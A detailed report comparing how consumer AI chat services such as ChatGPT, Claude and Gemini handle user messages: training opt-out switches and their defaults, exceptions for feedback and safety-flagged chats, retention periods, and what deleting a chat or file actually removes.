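# Privacy controls in consumer AI chat services: training, retention and what users can verify

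## What happens to a message sent to a chat service

An AI chat service is a website or app in which a person types, speaks or uploads something and a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, writes a reply. This report compares six: ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft, Meta AI from Meta, and Grok from Elon Musk's AI company. Many people confide in these services. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week and cites OpenAI's estimate that over a million of them discuss suicide. Each service offers privacy settings, usually as a few switches in a menu. There are more copies of a conversation than the one on the screen, and the effect of a switch depends on which copy it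 controls.

Providers often change the policies behind their privacy settings. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven rounds of changes between December 2024 and July 2026, most of them small; one mainly moved the start date of the previous round. A more important change came after 13 March 2026, when OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* gained a paragraph on feedback. Under it, giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can allow the whole conversation to be used for training, even if the user has opted out. Because policies change, the claims below are dated wherever possible. Some help pages show only a running label such as "Updated: 8 days ago", so the date given for them is the day the page was viewed. Several of Anthropic's help articles show no date at all.

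### The path of one message

When someone asks ChatGPT about a new diagnosis on their phone, OpenAI collects the text and any uploaded files, along with the phone's internet address, the time of the request, the device's name and identifiers, and a general location worked out from the internet address, according to its *US privacy policy* (10 September 2026). It collects precise location only if the user chooses to share it. The equivalent list in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (13 October 2026) is longer because Gemini can also act as a phone's assistant. It includes contacts, call and message logs, installed apps and the content of the screen. These kinds of records, usually called logs, can link a conversation to a person even when the text contains no name.

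The model runs on machines that the provider owns or rents, so the text has to reach those machines in a form that software can read. As of 28 October 2026, OpenAI stores content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and around the world. The service joins the new message to the earlier turns of the conversation, adds any standing instructions from the user, and passes all of this to the model. In the notation of *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), the model at turn *t* receives the history *x*ₜ = (*o*₀, *y*₁, *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁), where each *o* is a message from the user and each *y* a reply, and produces the next reply *y*ₜ. In practice, the service may replace the full history with a summary or the most recent part of the conversation.

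Generating a reply does not change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. ChatGPT can appear to recall what the user wrote five lines earlier because the service sends those lines through the model again.

Copies of a message remain after the service replies. The **saved chat** stays in the user's visible history until the user deletes it. The provider also holds a **back-end copy** on systems the user cannot see, and the two can be kept for different lengths of time. When a Claude user deletes a conversation, it leaves the history immediately, but the back-end copy may last up to 30 days longer, according to Anthropic's undated *How long do you store my data?* A temporary chat, which Claude calls an incognito chat, never enters the history, but the provider still holds a copy for a short time.

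Safety systems come next, though they may run while the conversation is still going on. OpenAI's September policy allows it to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. At Anthropic, automated systems flag conversations that appear to break the company's usage rules and produce classification scores, which Anthropic may keep for longer than the conversations themselves. Anthropic's undated *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says the company may analyse flagged chats and train its safety team's models on them, even if the user has not allowed training in general.

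Separately from the live conversation, providers also add some chats to a training set, the collection of text from which a later model learns. Anthropic detaches the chat from the user's ID, then uses automated tools to filter or blur sensitive details. It keeps the result in its training pipelines, separately from the chat in the user's history. OpenAI describes its preparation in less detail, as steps to reduce the amount of personal information in the training data. Training produces a new version of the model, with slightly different parameters, for all users. The model doesn't contain a searchable archive of chats, although models can sometimes reproduce specific pieces of their training data.

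Providers want real chats for this purpose because users correct the model for free, on things they actually need. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, sorted the user messages in a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. It found that 26.5% of the messages repeated an earlier request with feedback attached, and that the share was 83% after the fifth turn. Paid annotators supply similar judgements, but budgets limit how many, and the paper warns that high-quality data is running out.

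How much the chats improve the models is harder to determine. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on 14,000 real conversations. Their method compared the probability a model gave to each word of its reply before and after it was given the user's next message, then shifted the model towards the later probabilities. Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. A version half the size gained more, from 37.9 to 46.1, but did worse on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These modest gains on small models are weak evidence of how much ChatGPT or Claude improves from training on its own users' chats. The companies name broader aims. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lists better coding, analysis and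 reasoning, and safety systems that raise fewer false alarms.

### Four separate questions

A user who wonders whether a chat is private may have any of these in mind:

- Does the provider store the message?
- Does the provider train models on it?
- Can a person read it?
- Does it shape later answers to the same user?

Different parts of the service determine whether a chat is stored, read by employees or used for training, so one is a poor guide to the others. A provider can store a chat for years, or have an employee read it during an abuse investigation, without training on it.

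Training and memory are the easiest two to confuse. Memory carries facts from earlier chats into later ones. Software extracts facts from a user's conversations, keeps them in a separate record, and adds them to the text that accompanies that user's later questions, without changing the model. If the user in the example mentions the diagnosis in March, memory may bring it into their conversation about holiday insurance in June, but not into anyone else's. Training changes the model that everyone uses and gives it no record of who contributed what.

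Some users misunderstand how chat services handle memory and training. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. Some wrongly believed that nothing was kept beyond the dialogue window. Others mistook remembering for retraining, and one feared that personal data went into the model "from the very beginning". Kwesi and colleagues surveyed 354 American adults, one of whom could not tell whether training affects "only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Neither study can show how common each mistake is. However, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of what ChatGPT's memory kept from about 180,000 real conversations, cites earlier research in which most users assumed that a sensitive disclosure stays in the chat where they made it.

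ChatGPT used to control chat history and model training with a single switch called "Chat History & Training", according to BGR's *ChatGPT Got A Big Privacy Upgrade*. Beebom's *OpenAI Finally Relents; You Can Disable Model Training in ChatGPT* reports that users who wanted to keep their history but stay out of training had to file a request on a separate website. OpenAI separated the two settings in May 2024. Anthropic still partly links storage to training, since a user who allows training also agrees to longer storage.

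If the person with the diagnosis has a ChatGPT Plus account and turns off the setting now called "Improve the model for everyone", new conversations stay out of training, with some exceptions. The chat about the diagnosis remains in the history, because the setting doesn't delete or hide chats, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as of 4 November 2026. Memory has its own setting, so the diagnosis can still turn up in a later answer. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model. Turning off the setting removes only the last reason.

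Google's "Keep activity" setting for Gemini does more than the similar-looking switch in ChatGPT. As of 26 October 2026, it controls both storage and training. When it is off, new chats no longer appear in the user's activity, Google does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, and it keeps them for 72 hours. Human reviewers may still see them for safety purposes. Turning the setting off also makes some connected apps unavailable.

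A temporary chat in ChatGPT creates no memories, but it can draw on existing ones if the user starts it in personalised form. The diagnosis from March could therefore influence a temporary chat. Even if a user has switched memory off, OpenAI's safety features may still use limited context in rare, high-risk situations.

### Plans, defaults and the removal of names

Whether a chat can be used for training depends first on the type of account. A **consumer plan** is a personal account, free or paid, under the provider's consumer terms. A **business plan** is an account that an organisation manages under commercial terms. ChatGPT Plus and Pro and Claude Pro and Max are paid, but they are still consumer plans. Anthropic counts Claude for Work, its government and education products and its developer interface as commercial.

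A setting is **on by default** if the provider uses the data unless the user turns the setting off; lawyers and journalists often call this an opt-out. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI had training on by default for ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, and off by default for its Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces. In 2025 Anthropic turned training on by default for Claude's consumer plans, having previously trained on consumer chats only if users enabled the setting. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) recorded the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks revisions to online terms. Business users get a more protective default on training, but under OpenAI's September policy the administrator of a ChatGPT business account can gain access to its members' content.

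Providers often say that they remove identifying details from chats before using them, but de-identifying a chat is different from anonymising it. **De-identified data** has no names or account links, but someone might still recognise the person. For example, a woman who writes that she is the only midwife on a small island and then describes her illness has identified herself without giving her name. **Anonymised data** no longer allows anyone to reasonably identify a person, and data-protection law no longer covers it.

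The providers' own policies indicate that de-identified messages can still be linked to users. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2024), since replaced, provided for separating flagged material from the user's ID before training on it, but reserved the right to re-identify that material to enforce the company's rules. In its September 2026 policy, OpenAI promises not to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it, which would be unnecessary if re-identification were impossible. Language models have also made it easier to identify people from their writing. Research that Kwesi and colleagues cite found that models can infer personal attributes from ordinary-looking text with up to 85% accuracy, even when the writers had tried to disguise themselves.

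Removing the account link also means that the user can no longer delete the copy. OpenAI's 30-day deletion does not cover chats that it has already de-identified and detached from the account, and Google keeps chats that reviewers have read even after the user deletes the originals. Google states in its October notice that the Gemini settings do not control its processing of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Users who object have no setting to turn this off, and have to trust Google's judgement that the data is anonymous and not merely de-identified.

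## The setting that controls training

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot each have a **training setting**, an account switch that decides whether the company may use a person's chats to train later models. All four turn it on by default for typed chats, so people who never change it contribute their conversations. The setting's name and many of its other details differ between companies.

OpenAI calls its switch "Improve the model for everyone". Anthropic has used at least three labels for its own. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) gives "Help improve Claude", and Privacy International's guide *Claude* gives "You can help improve Claude" for the mobile app. By 29 August 2026, the label in Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* was "Help Improve our AI models". Users following an old guide can look in the Privacy menu, where all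 three sources place the switch.

Google's switch is harder to recognise because its name, "Keep activity", refers only to storage. In *Google Gemini is accessing your data*, the British consumer organisation Which? warns that reviewers may read some of the chats of people who keep Gemini's default settings, and directs them to this switch. Copilot has separate switches for typed conversations and speech. According to Brink's *Enable or Disable Model Training in Copilot*, a set of instructions on a Windows forum, the text switch was on by default and the voice switch was off by default in March 2025.

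| Service | Name of the switch | Where it sits | Starting position | What it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Improve the model for everyone | Settings, then Data controls | On for Free, Plus and Pro | Prompts, replies, images and files | OpenAI, 4 November 2026 |
| Claude | Help Improve our AI models | Settings, then Privacy | On, unless the user declines at sign-up | Whole conversations and coding sessions | Anthropic, 29 August 2026 |
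| Gemini | Keep activity | Gemini Apps activity | On | Chats, uploads, shared screens and transcripts of speech; also controls storage | Google, 26 October 2026 |
| Copilot | Model training on text; Model training on voice | Settings, then the account name, then Privacy | Text on, voice off | Conversations, but not uploaded files | Brink, March 2025 |

The names and positions of the Copilot switches are the oldest entries in the table, and Microsoft may have moved or renamed the switches since. According to Microsoft's help pages, users can opt out of model training at any time. Training, personalisation and personalised advertising are separate choices, so turning off one does not turn off the other two.

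Grok and Meta AI also collect conversations to improve their responses, according to *How To Stop AI Companies From Training On Your Data* (James, 2026), an Engadget guide to opting out. The details for these two services date from 2025 and are less certain than those in the table. In 2025, Grok had a switch in its data controls, and Meta gave people in the European Union a form to object to training.

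Three smaller rivals, DeepSeek (China), Mistral (France) and Perplexity (US), also let consumers opt out of training in 2025. Perplexity called its switch "AI data retention", a name that, like Google's, does not mention training. These menus may have changed since.

### What the switch covers

The person with the new diagnosis might upload a scan report and ask what it means. In ChatGPT, if the setting is on, OpenAI may train on the question, the reply and the file. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI named images and files among the content it may use. Claude's training material includes the entire conversation and any content in it, according to Anthropic's undated *Is my data used for model training?* Google saves uploads in the user's Gemini activity and trains on that activity.

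In an older version of its privacy FAQ, Microsoft promises not to train Copilot's generative models on uploaded files, whatever the user's privacy settings. But the training setting applies to conversations about those files, including a reply from Copilot that a scan shows a small growth on the left kidney.

Anthropic draws a similar line around connectors, which link Claude to other services such as Google Drive. The training material excludes the raw content Claude retrieves through a connector but includes text that a user copies from the same document into the chat. It also includes users' custom styles and their conversation preferences, which are standing instructions that go with a conversation. A user who writes in their preferences that they are a nurse with epilepsy adds that fact to every conversation Anthropic may train on. The training material also includes data that Anthropic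 collects while someone uses Claude for Chrome, which works inside the browser.

"Keep activity" covers the widest range of material because Gemini works with many other Google products. Google Photos' rules apply to a picture stored there until its owner shares it with Gemini. After that, Google may use the picture to improve its services, with help from human reviewers. When Gemini operates an Android app for the user, to order food for instance, it takes screenshots of the app, and Google uses those too. Gemini can also start recording by accident after a noise that resembles "Hey Google". With the setting on, Google uses transcripts of these recordings to reduce accidental activations.

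Gemini users also lose more by opting out than users of the other three services do. As of 26 October 2026, Gemini can use a remote browser or a remote computer only if "Keep activity" is on, and turning the setting off cuts Gemini's access to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google's document editor. A person who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to let Google train on their chats.

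In ChatGPT, archiving a chat does not exclude it from training. Neither does locking it, which hides it from the sidebar and search. A temporary chat is excluded from training, but if the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat and follows the account's training setting.

### Accounts, ages and regions

The ChatGPT setting applies to the whole account, according to OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync*, so turning it off on a phone also turns it off on the web. People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also turn training off, but OpenAI saves their choice only in the browser they used. Someone who turns training off on a home computer and then uses ChatGPT signed out at a library has to turn it off again.

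The effect of signing out depends on the service. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, an undated announcement that the company would train on consumer data, limits training to people signed in to a Microsoft account, so signed-out Copilot users don't need to turn it off. Google's general privacy policy governs signed-out Gemini chats, and neither the Gemini privacy notice nor the "Keep activity" setting applies to them. Users must sign in to manage their Gemini activity.

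Microsoft's announcement also excludes the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) "until further notice", and users there would not see the setting. A Copilot guide from DeleteMe, a company that sells privacy services, lists two more exclusions: people signed in with a work or school account, and people using Copilot inside home versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook. Microsoft can therefore train on a question someone asks on Copilot's website but not on the same question they ask in Word.

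A parent or guardian who has linked their ChatGPT account to a teenager's may manage the teenager's training setting through parental controls, which can stop the teenager from changing it. OpenAI lists Free, Plus and Pro when it describes the default setting, but not Go, a paid personal plan that appears elsewhere on the same page. Its general rule is that it may train on content from services for individuals, so the setting is probably on by default for Go too, and subscribers can check it in their accounts.

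### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Claude did not always have training on by default. Under the policy that took effect on 5 June 2024, Anthropic promised not to train its models on what consumers typed or on Claude's replies, with three exceptions: conversations its systems had flagged for safety review, material users had reported (through the feedback buttons, for example), and chats from users who had explicitly opted in.

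On 28 August 2025 Anthropic announced that this would change for Claude Free, Pro and Max accounts, including when subscribers used them with Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic would train on these users' chats and coding sessions if their training setting was on. Its commercial products kept their existing terms. New users would choose their setting while signing up. Existing users would see a pop-up window asking them to choose, and after a deadline they could not continue using Claude until they had done so.

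MacRumors, reporting on the day, gave the deadline as 28 September. Anthropic later postponed it to 8 October.

Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice over whether their data could improve Claude. Wheeler described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. In *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*, Tom's Guide called it a reversal of the company's earlier stance. Wheeler's description is the most exact, because consumers could already opt in under the 2024 policy, and the change altered what happens to people who accept the settings they are shown.

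To Anthropic's credit, existing users had to make a selection, so nobody's chats moved into training merely because they had missed an email. Users could also refuse and keep both the service and their existing 30-day storage period. Those who accepted also agreed to let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years. How free the choice was depends partly on the design of the pop-up, including whether its switch started on or off.

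The new terms also applied only to new or resumed chats. If a user had finished a conversation in 2024, when Anthropic had promised not to train on it, accepting the new terms did not turn it into training material. This limit matters because a privacy policy describes what a company does under the current version, and Anthropic could replace its 2024 promise within about a month.

Anthropic has also changed the wording of its commitment. In its summary of the July 2026 policy, the company lists users' control over whether their conversations improve its models as an unchanged commitment. This is weaker than the 2024 promise because it protects only people who use the control.

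### Whether opting out works backwards

OpenAI promises that after a user turns off ChatGPT's training setting, new conversations will not train its models. The promise does not mention earlier conversations. If someone has a conversation in March with training on and turns the setting off in June, then on a plain reading OpenAI may still use the March conversation. It is also unclear what happens if the user adds a message to that conversation in July. After opting out, starting new chats is the more cautious choice than continuing old ones.

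Turning off Google's "Keep activity" setting likewise affects only future chats. Earlier chats stay in the activity log until the user deletes them or Google's automatic deletion removes them, so people who want those chats out of training also have to delete them.

As of 10 July 2026, if a Claude user turns the training setting off, Anthropic will not use their new or previously stored chats in future training runs. Deleting a conversation also keeps it out of future runs, even if the setting stays on. Neither step withdraws data from a training run already under way or changes models that have finished training, and there is no simple way to remove one person's contribution from a trained model.

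Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID before it uses them for training, but to keep its promise to leave an old chat out of the next run, it has to know whose chat it was. It could check the setting each time it assembles a new training set, before it removes the IDs, or it could keep some private means of matching the detached copies to accounts. Anthropic does not say in its help articles which method it uses. If it can still match the copies to accounts, they are less separate from the user than the word "de-linked" suggests.

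At Anthropic, turning training on affects only chats that the user starts or resumes afterwards. A **resumed chat** is an old conversation to which the user adds something new. If someone turns the setting on in September, a conversation from February becomes available for training only if they later add to it, even with a message as short as "thanks, that worked".

Anthropic counts the entire related conversation as training material, so one new message in October appears to make the messages from February eligible too. There is a technical reason to expect this, since Claude wrote the October reply with the earlier turns as context, and a training example built from that reply would make little sense without them. The rule therefore protects old conversations only until the user resumes them. A user who has turned training on and wants to follow up on an old sensitive chat can open a new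 one, or use an incognito chat, which Anthropic does not use to improve Claude regardless of the setting.

Google has a switch for recordings that is separate from "Keep activity". It covers audio from conversations with Gemini, and video and shared screens from Gemini Live, a mode for talking to the model in real time. If a user turns it on, Google may use recordings already stored in their activity as well as future ones, so turning it on for a single afternoon could let Google use months of stored audio. Turning it off later affects only future recordings.

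### Products with their own switches

The main training switch does not cover everything a company offers. OpenAI has the most separate switches. Voice conversations in ChatGPT have their own control, separate from the switch for typed chats, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*. A user who has turned off "Improve the model for everyone" and also speaks to ChatGPT should check both controls.

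Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has a separate setting called "Include environments" in its menu. The ordinary data controls apply to the tasks that users give to Codex, while this setting controls whether OpenAI may also train on context from the environments in which Codex works. That context may be more sensitive than the request, for example when a programmer asks for a one-line fix to a program that contains a client's unpublished code. Neither the ChatGPT switch nor a request through OpenAI's privacy website changes this setting.

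Lists of products with separate training settings can go out of date within months. On 13 March 2026, OpenAI told users on a help page that Sora, its video generator, had its own training switch and that changing the ChatGPT setting would not affect it. By August, the page no longer mentioned Sora and listed Codex among its examples instead.

Google's recordings switch is off by default, while "Keep activity" is on. As a result, when someone talks to Gemini Live, Google by default leaves the audio out of training but includes the transcript, which "Keep activity" covers. Recordings from Gemini for Home, Google's assistant for household devices, have a separate switch that users manage in their Google Home history.

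Anthropic has the simplest arrangement. One switch covers chats with Claude, coding sessions in Claude Code on a personal account, and data from Claude for Chrome.

People can also opt out through OpenAI's privacy portal, a website for requests about personal data, by choosing "do not train on my content". On its help page, OpenAI describes both the portal and the switch, then promises that new conversations will stay out of training "once you opt out", without distinguishing between the two methods. Either one therefore appears to be enough for ordinary ChatGPT conversations, although OpenAI does not say so outright.

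In March 2026, opting out through the portal also covered Sora, but using the ChatGPT switch did not. This suggests that the portal request applies to OpenAI's consumer services generally, and the switch only to ChatGPT and products that share its settings. A cautious user can do both without losing anything, but still has to visit the Codex menu.

### What continues when the setting is off

Turning off the training setting does not end all use of a person's chats to improve AI systems. Giving feedback is the easiest way to send a chat to the company after opting out. At OpenAI, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training. If someone discusses an illness for an hour and then clicks thumbs-down because ChatGPT got a date wrong, OpenAI could train on the entire discussion.

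Along with the feedback, Anthropic stores the entire conversation, including the user's custom styles and preferences, for up to five years. It removes the user's ID before using this material, and may train its models on it. It leaves out raw content from connectors, as it does for ordinary training, and promises not to combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

Google collects the most data through feedback. If a user sends feedback about a Gemini reply while "Keep activity" is off, Google collects context that can include the last 24 hours of the user's chats, along with uploads and data from connected apps in those chats. A complaint about a bad recipe could include that morning's conversation about a medical result. Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to develop its products, services and machine-learning technologies. Users who have opted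 out can avoid this by not using the feedback buttons.

OpenAI treats conversations with its support staff differently from feedback. It may use support conversations to improve its models only if training is enabled in the user's settings, so someone who has opted out can report a fault through support without contributing the exchange to training.

Safety systems are a larger exception, because the user does not choose to trigger them. Anthropic may use flagged chats even when training is off. In August 2026 it listed four purposes: improving its internal trust and safety models, detecting harmful content, enforcing its policies and advancing its safety research. The last could cover much more than policing the service, depending on what the company counts as safety research. Under the 2024 policy, Anthropic could also use flagged material to train "internal generative models", which write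 text rather than only classify it.

There is a reasonable argument for this exception. A company needs examples of attempts to build a weapon or defraud pensioners in order to recognise them, and the people making those attempts would be especially likely to opt out if they could. But automated systems make mistakes, so the exception will also apply to some people who broke no rule, such as a crime novelist asking about poisons.

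Google has a comparable exception, though its limits are less clear. It still uses chats for safety purposes when "Keep activity" is off. In explaining its legal grounds to people in the EU and UK, it gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of protecting people from harm. But Google also promises not to use these chats to train its AI models unless the user sends feedback. The two statements are consistent only if safety classifiers, which are usually machine-learning models themselves, do not count as AI models. Google does not define that term there.

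OpenAI has a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programmes, which support more sensitive work. When someone uses one of them, Daybreak, on a personal account, OpenAI may use content from those sessions to improve its models even if "Improve the model for everyone" is off. OpenAI says this helps it strengthen safeguards against the misuse of its models in cyberattacks. The setting still applies outside those sessions. Few ordinary users will meet this exception, but it shows that OpenAI can set different terms for particular features while the main switch stays off. Similarly, joining Anthropic's Trusted Tester Program counts as opting in to training.

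Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic could train on flagged chats, feedback and chats from people who had opted in. Nearly the same exceptions apply today to a Claude user who turns training off. Since the 2025 change, consumers have had to opt out to get roughly the treatment they all previously received by default.

The exception that gives users least control is Google's creation of anonymised data to improve its services, which no Gemini setting governs. Elsewhere in Google's notice, the services it improves with users' data include the generative models behind Gemini. If "services" has the same meaning here, an anonymised version of a chat could contribute to a model even after the user has turned "Keep activity" off. Google may intend something much more limited, such as counting how many people ask about holidays, but the notice does not restrict it to that. Anthropic likewise allows itself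 to anonymise or de-identify personal data for research or statistical purposes, and to keep the resulting data for longer than the original.

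## How long chats are kept and what deletion removes

The training setting controls what a provider may do with a chat, but separate rules for each copy determine how long the provider keeps it. A **retention period** is the longest time the provider says it will keep a given copy, though it may delete the copy sooner.

The periods below apply to consumer plans. The ChatGPT periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, as of 18 November 2026, and its May 2026 privacy policy. The Claude periods come from Anthropic's help article on storage, as of 10 July 2026, and the Gemini periods come from Google's privacy notice and help pages of June and July 2026. "No stated limit" means the company gives no specific period for keeping that copy.

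| Copy | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Back-end copy after deletion | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No stated limit |
| Temporary chat | Up to 30 days | No separate period | 72 hours |
| Flagged chat | No stated limit | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | No stated limit |
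| Chat sent as feedback | No stated limit | 5 years | Up to 3 years |
| Chat picked for human review | No stated limit | No separate period | Up to 3 years |
| Copy for training | No stated limit | Up to 5 years, de-identified | No separate period |

A saved chat in ChatGPT has no expiry date, so a conversation about an illness from 2023 is still in the user's account even if they never reopened it. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months by default, which protects people who never look at the settings. Users can turn this off by selecting "Don't auto-delete activity".

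Google's automatic deletion does not delete chats that human reviewers have read. The company keeps those for up to three years, along with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. If a user sets automatic deletion to three months and a reviewer reads one of their chats in the first week, Google can keep its copy for almost three years after the chat is deleted from the user's account.

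Anthropic gives the most detail about flagged chats. It may keep the text for two years and its safety systems' scores for the chat for seven years, so it can hold the scores for up to five years after the text is deleted. The help article doesn't specify whether the scores stay linked to the account. OpenAI may keep content it has banned for breaking its usage policies, or the data of a banned account, but doesn't specify how long it keeps either.

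Microsoft, Meta and Grok's maker have published less, and these details date from 2025, so users should check them. Microsoft stored Copilot conversations for 18 months by default, but users could delete them earlier. Grok's maker promised to remove deleted conversations within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal reasons, and applied the same limit to Grok's temporary chats. Meta gave no fixed period for Meta AI. Users could delete their chats, but Meta's privacy policy allowed it to keep information for as long as its products or legal duties required.

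### Temporary chats

OpenAI can keep a temporary ChatGPT chat for up to 30 days, which it says is for safety purposes. An ordinary chat that the user deletes the same day can stay on its systems just as long, so the advantages of a temporary chat are in training and memory rather than shorter storage.

According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* (27 October 2026), saving a temporary chat removes the 30-day limit. ChatGPT may also put any files from that chat in the user's Library, a separate store for uploads.

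Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, compared with OpenAI's limit of 30 days. It uses the last 24 hours of the conversation to write replies and keeps the rest partly in case a system fails. It also keeps chats for 72 hours when "Keep activity" is off. Anthropic's article on storage gives no separate period for incognito chats, and the nearest guide it offers is the 30-day limit for deleted conversations.

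OpenAI can train on conversations that users rate but does not specify whether this includes temporary chats, so it is safer not to rate them.

### One chat, deleted after nine days

Suppose the person with the new diagnosis writes about it on 1 January, gives one reply a thumbs-down that day, and deletes the chat on 10 January. They have a personal account and don't change the training setting. Automated systems do not flag the chat, and no court has ordered the company to preserve it. The company may still hold these copies.

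| Service and training setting | 15 January | 9 February | One year after deletion | Three years after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, on | Back-end copy; training copy | Training copy, once the day ends | Training copy | Training copy |
| ChatGPT, off | Back-end copy; training copy because of the rating | Training copy because of the rating, once the day ends | Training copy because of the rating | Training copy because of the rating |
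| Claude, on | Back-end copy; training copy; feedback copy | Training copy; feedback copy, once the day ends | Training copy; feedback copy | Training copy; feedback copy |
| Claude, off | Back-end copy; feedback copy | Feedback copy, once the day ends | Feedback copy | Feedback copy |
| Gemini, on | Back-end copy; reviewed copy; feedback copy | Perhaps a back-end copy; reviewed copy; feedback copy | Reviewed copy; feedback copy | Probably none |
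| Gemini, off | Feedback copy | Feedback copy | Feedback copy | Probably none |

**ChatGPT.** The chat disappears from the user's account on 10 January, and neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. OpenAI schedules the back-end copy for permanent deletion within 30 days, by 9 February. That deadline does not apply to a de-identified training copy.

Whether such a copy exists depends on how quickly OpenAI prepares chats for training, which it does not publish. Deleting a chat after nine days is far too late if preparation takes a few hours, but probably soon enough if it takes months. Deleting early can only help, but the user cannot find out whether it did.

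Even with the training setting off, rating a response means the conversation can be used for training. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps rated conversations or whether deleting the chat withdraws them. The table therefore shows a possible training copy three years later. Without the thumbs-down, OpenAI should have deleted the ordinary copy by the end of 9 February under the 30-day rule.

**Claude.** Anthropic has the same 30-day deadline to delete the back-end copy. If training is on, deleting a chat keeps it out of future training runs, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it erases the de-identified copy or just leaves it unused.

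When a user submits feedback on a chat, Anthropic keeps a copy of the chat for five years, regardless of the user's training setting. The company does not explain whether it may still train on that copy after the user deletes the chat.

If Anthropic's safety systems flag the chat, perhaps because the user asked how many tablets would be dangerous, the company may keep the text for up to two years, whether training is on or off. It may keep the chat's safety scores for up to seven years.

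**Gemini.** With "Keep activity" on, the chat leaves the user's activity log on 10 January. Google then begins deleting it from its storage, but its help page on Gemini activity doesn't specify how long this takes. Google's general retention page, which covers all its products, has for years listed about two months for full deletion and up to six months for encrypted backups. On those figures, a back-end copy could easily still exist on 9 February but should not exist a year later.

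Reviewers see only some Gemini chats, but the thumbs-down makes them more likely to see this one, because trained teams review feedback. Google keeps reviewed chats and feedback for up to three years. The user's deletion on 10 January does not affect them, because they are no longer linked to the account. Google does not say whether the three years start with the rating, the review or something else, so it might still hold a copy for a few weeks after the third anniversary of the deletion.

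With "Keep activity" off, Google keeps the ordinary copy for only three days, until 4 January. The user has nothing to delete on the 10th because the chat never appeared in their activity. But the thumbs-down on 1 January lets Google keep that day's health conversation for up to three years.

In all three services, a person who has turned training off protects their privacy more by not rating replies than by deleting the chat quickly. Neither choice affects chats that the company flags or is legally required to keep.

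### Actions that delete nothing

Archiving a chat in ChatGPT removes it from the sidebar but does not delete it. According to OpenAI's *How to delete your account*, the company retains archived chats just as it does other chats, and users can find them in the settings. If ChatGPT used data from a connected app such as Gmail in the conversation, that data may also stay in the archived chat.

Turning off training in ChatGPT or Claude does not delete existing chats. Anthropic also does not promise to erase the de-identified copies it already has.

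Google's "Keep activity" menu lets users choose "Turn off" or "Turn off and delete activity". The first option leaves old chats in place, so users who also want to delete them have to pick the second.

### What deletion leaves behind

Uploaded files often remain after the user deletes the conversation. ChatGPT can save an upload separately from the chat, in the Library or a similar store called Space. If the user in the example uploaded a scan report and then deleted the conversation about it, the report may still be there, and they would have to delete it separately.

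Two other ChatGPT features keep files in the same way. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose, and OpenAI keeps the files the user gave it as background knowledge until someone deletes the GPT. A project is a folder for related chats and files, and OpenAI keeps each file in it until the user deletes the file or the project. After deletion, the 30-day deadline applies, with the same security and legal exceptions.

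Gemini users have more places to check for stored data. Gemini keeps a user's standing instructions until the user deletes them. Source files for notebooks are in a separate product with its own terms. Gemini Spark, a feature that carries out tasks for the user, can work through a remote browser and a remote computer, where it saves files and code. Those files can include sensitive information from connected apps, and users can clear them only in Spark's own settings. A shared chat's public link keeps working after the user deletes the chat.

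Deleting a chat does not delete the copies that connected services hold. If a user asks Gemini to put a hospital appointment in Google Calendar and then deletes the chat, the appointment stays in the calendar. Google warns that other apps, including those from other companies, keep what Gemini sends them under their own policies. Information can also leave a temporary chat in ChatGPT, because some custom GPTs send it to outside services through what OpenAI calls actions. Those services may keep it for more than 30 days and use it for other purposes.

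According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, disconnecting Gmail or Google Drive prevents ChatGPT from reading more data from it, but data already copied into a conversation stays there unless the user deletes the conversation. Gemini works similarly. If someone deletes an email in Gmail, it may take days before Gemini's answers reflect the change.

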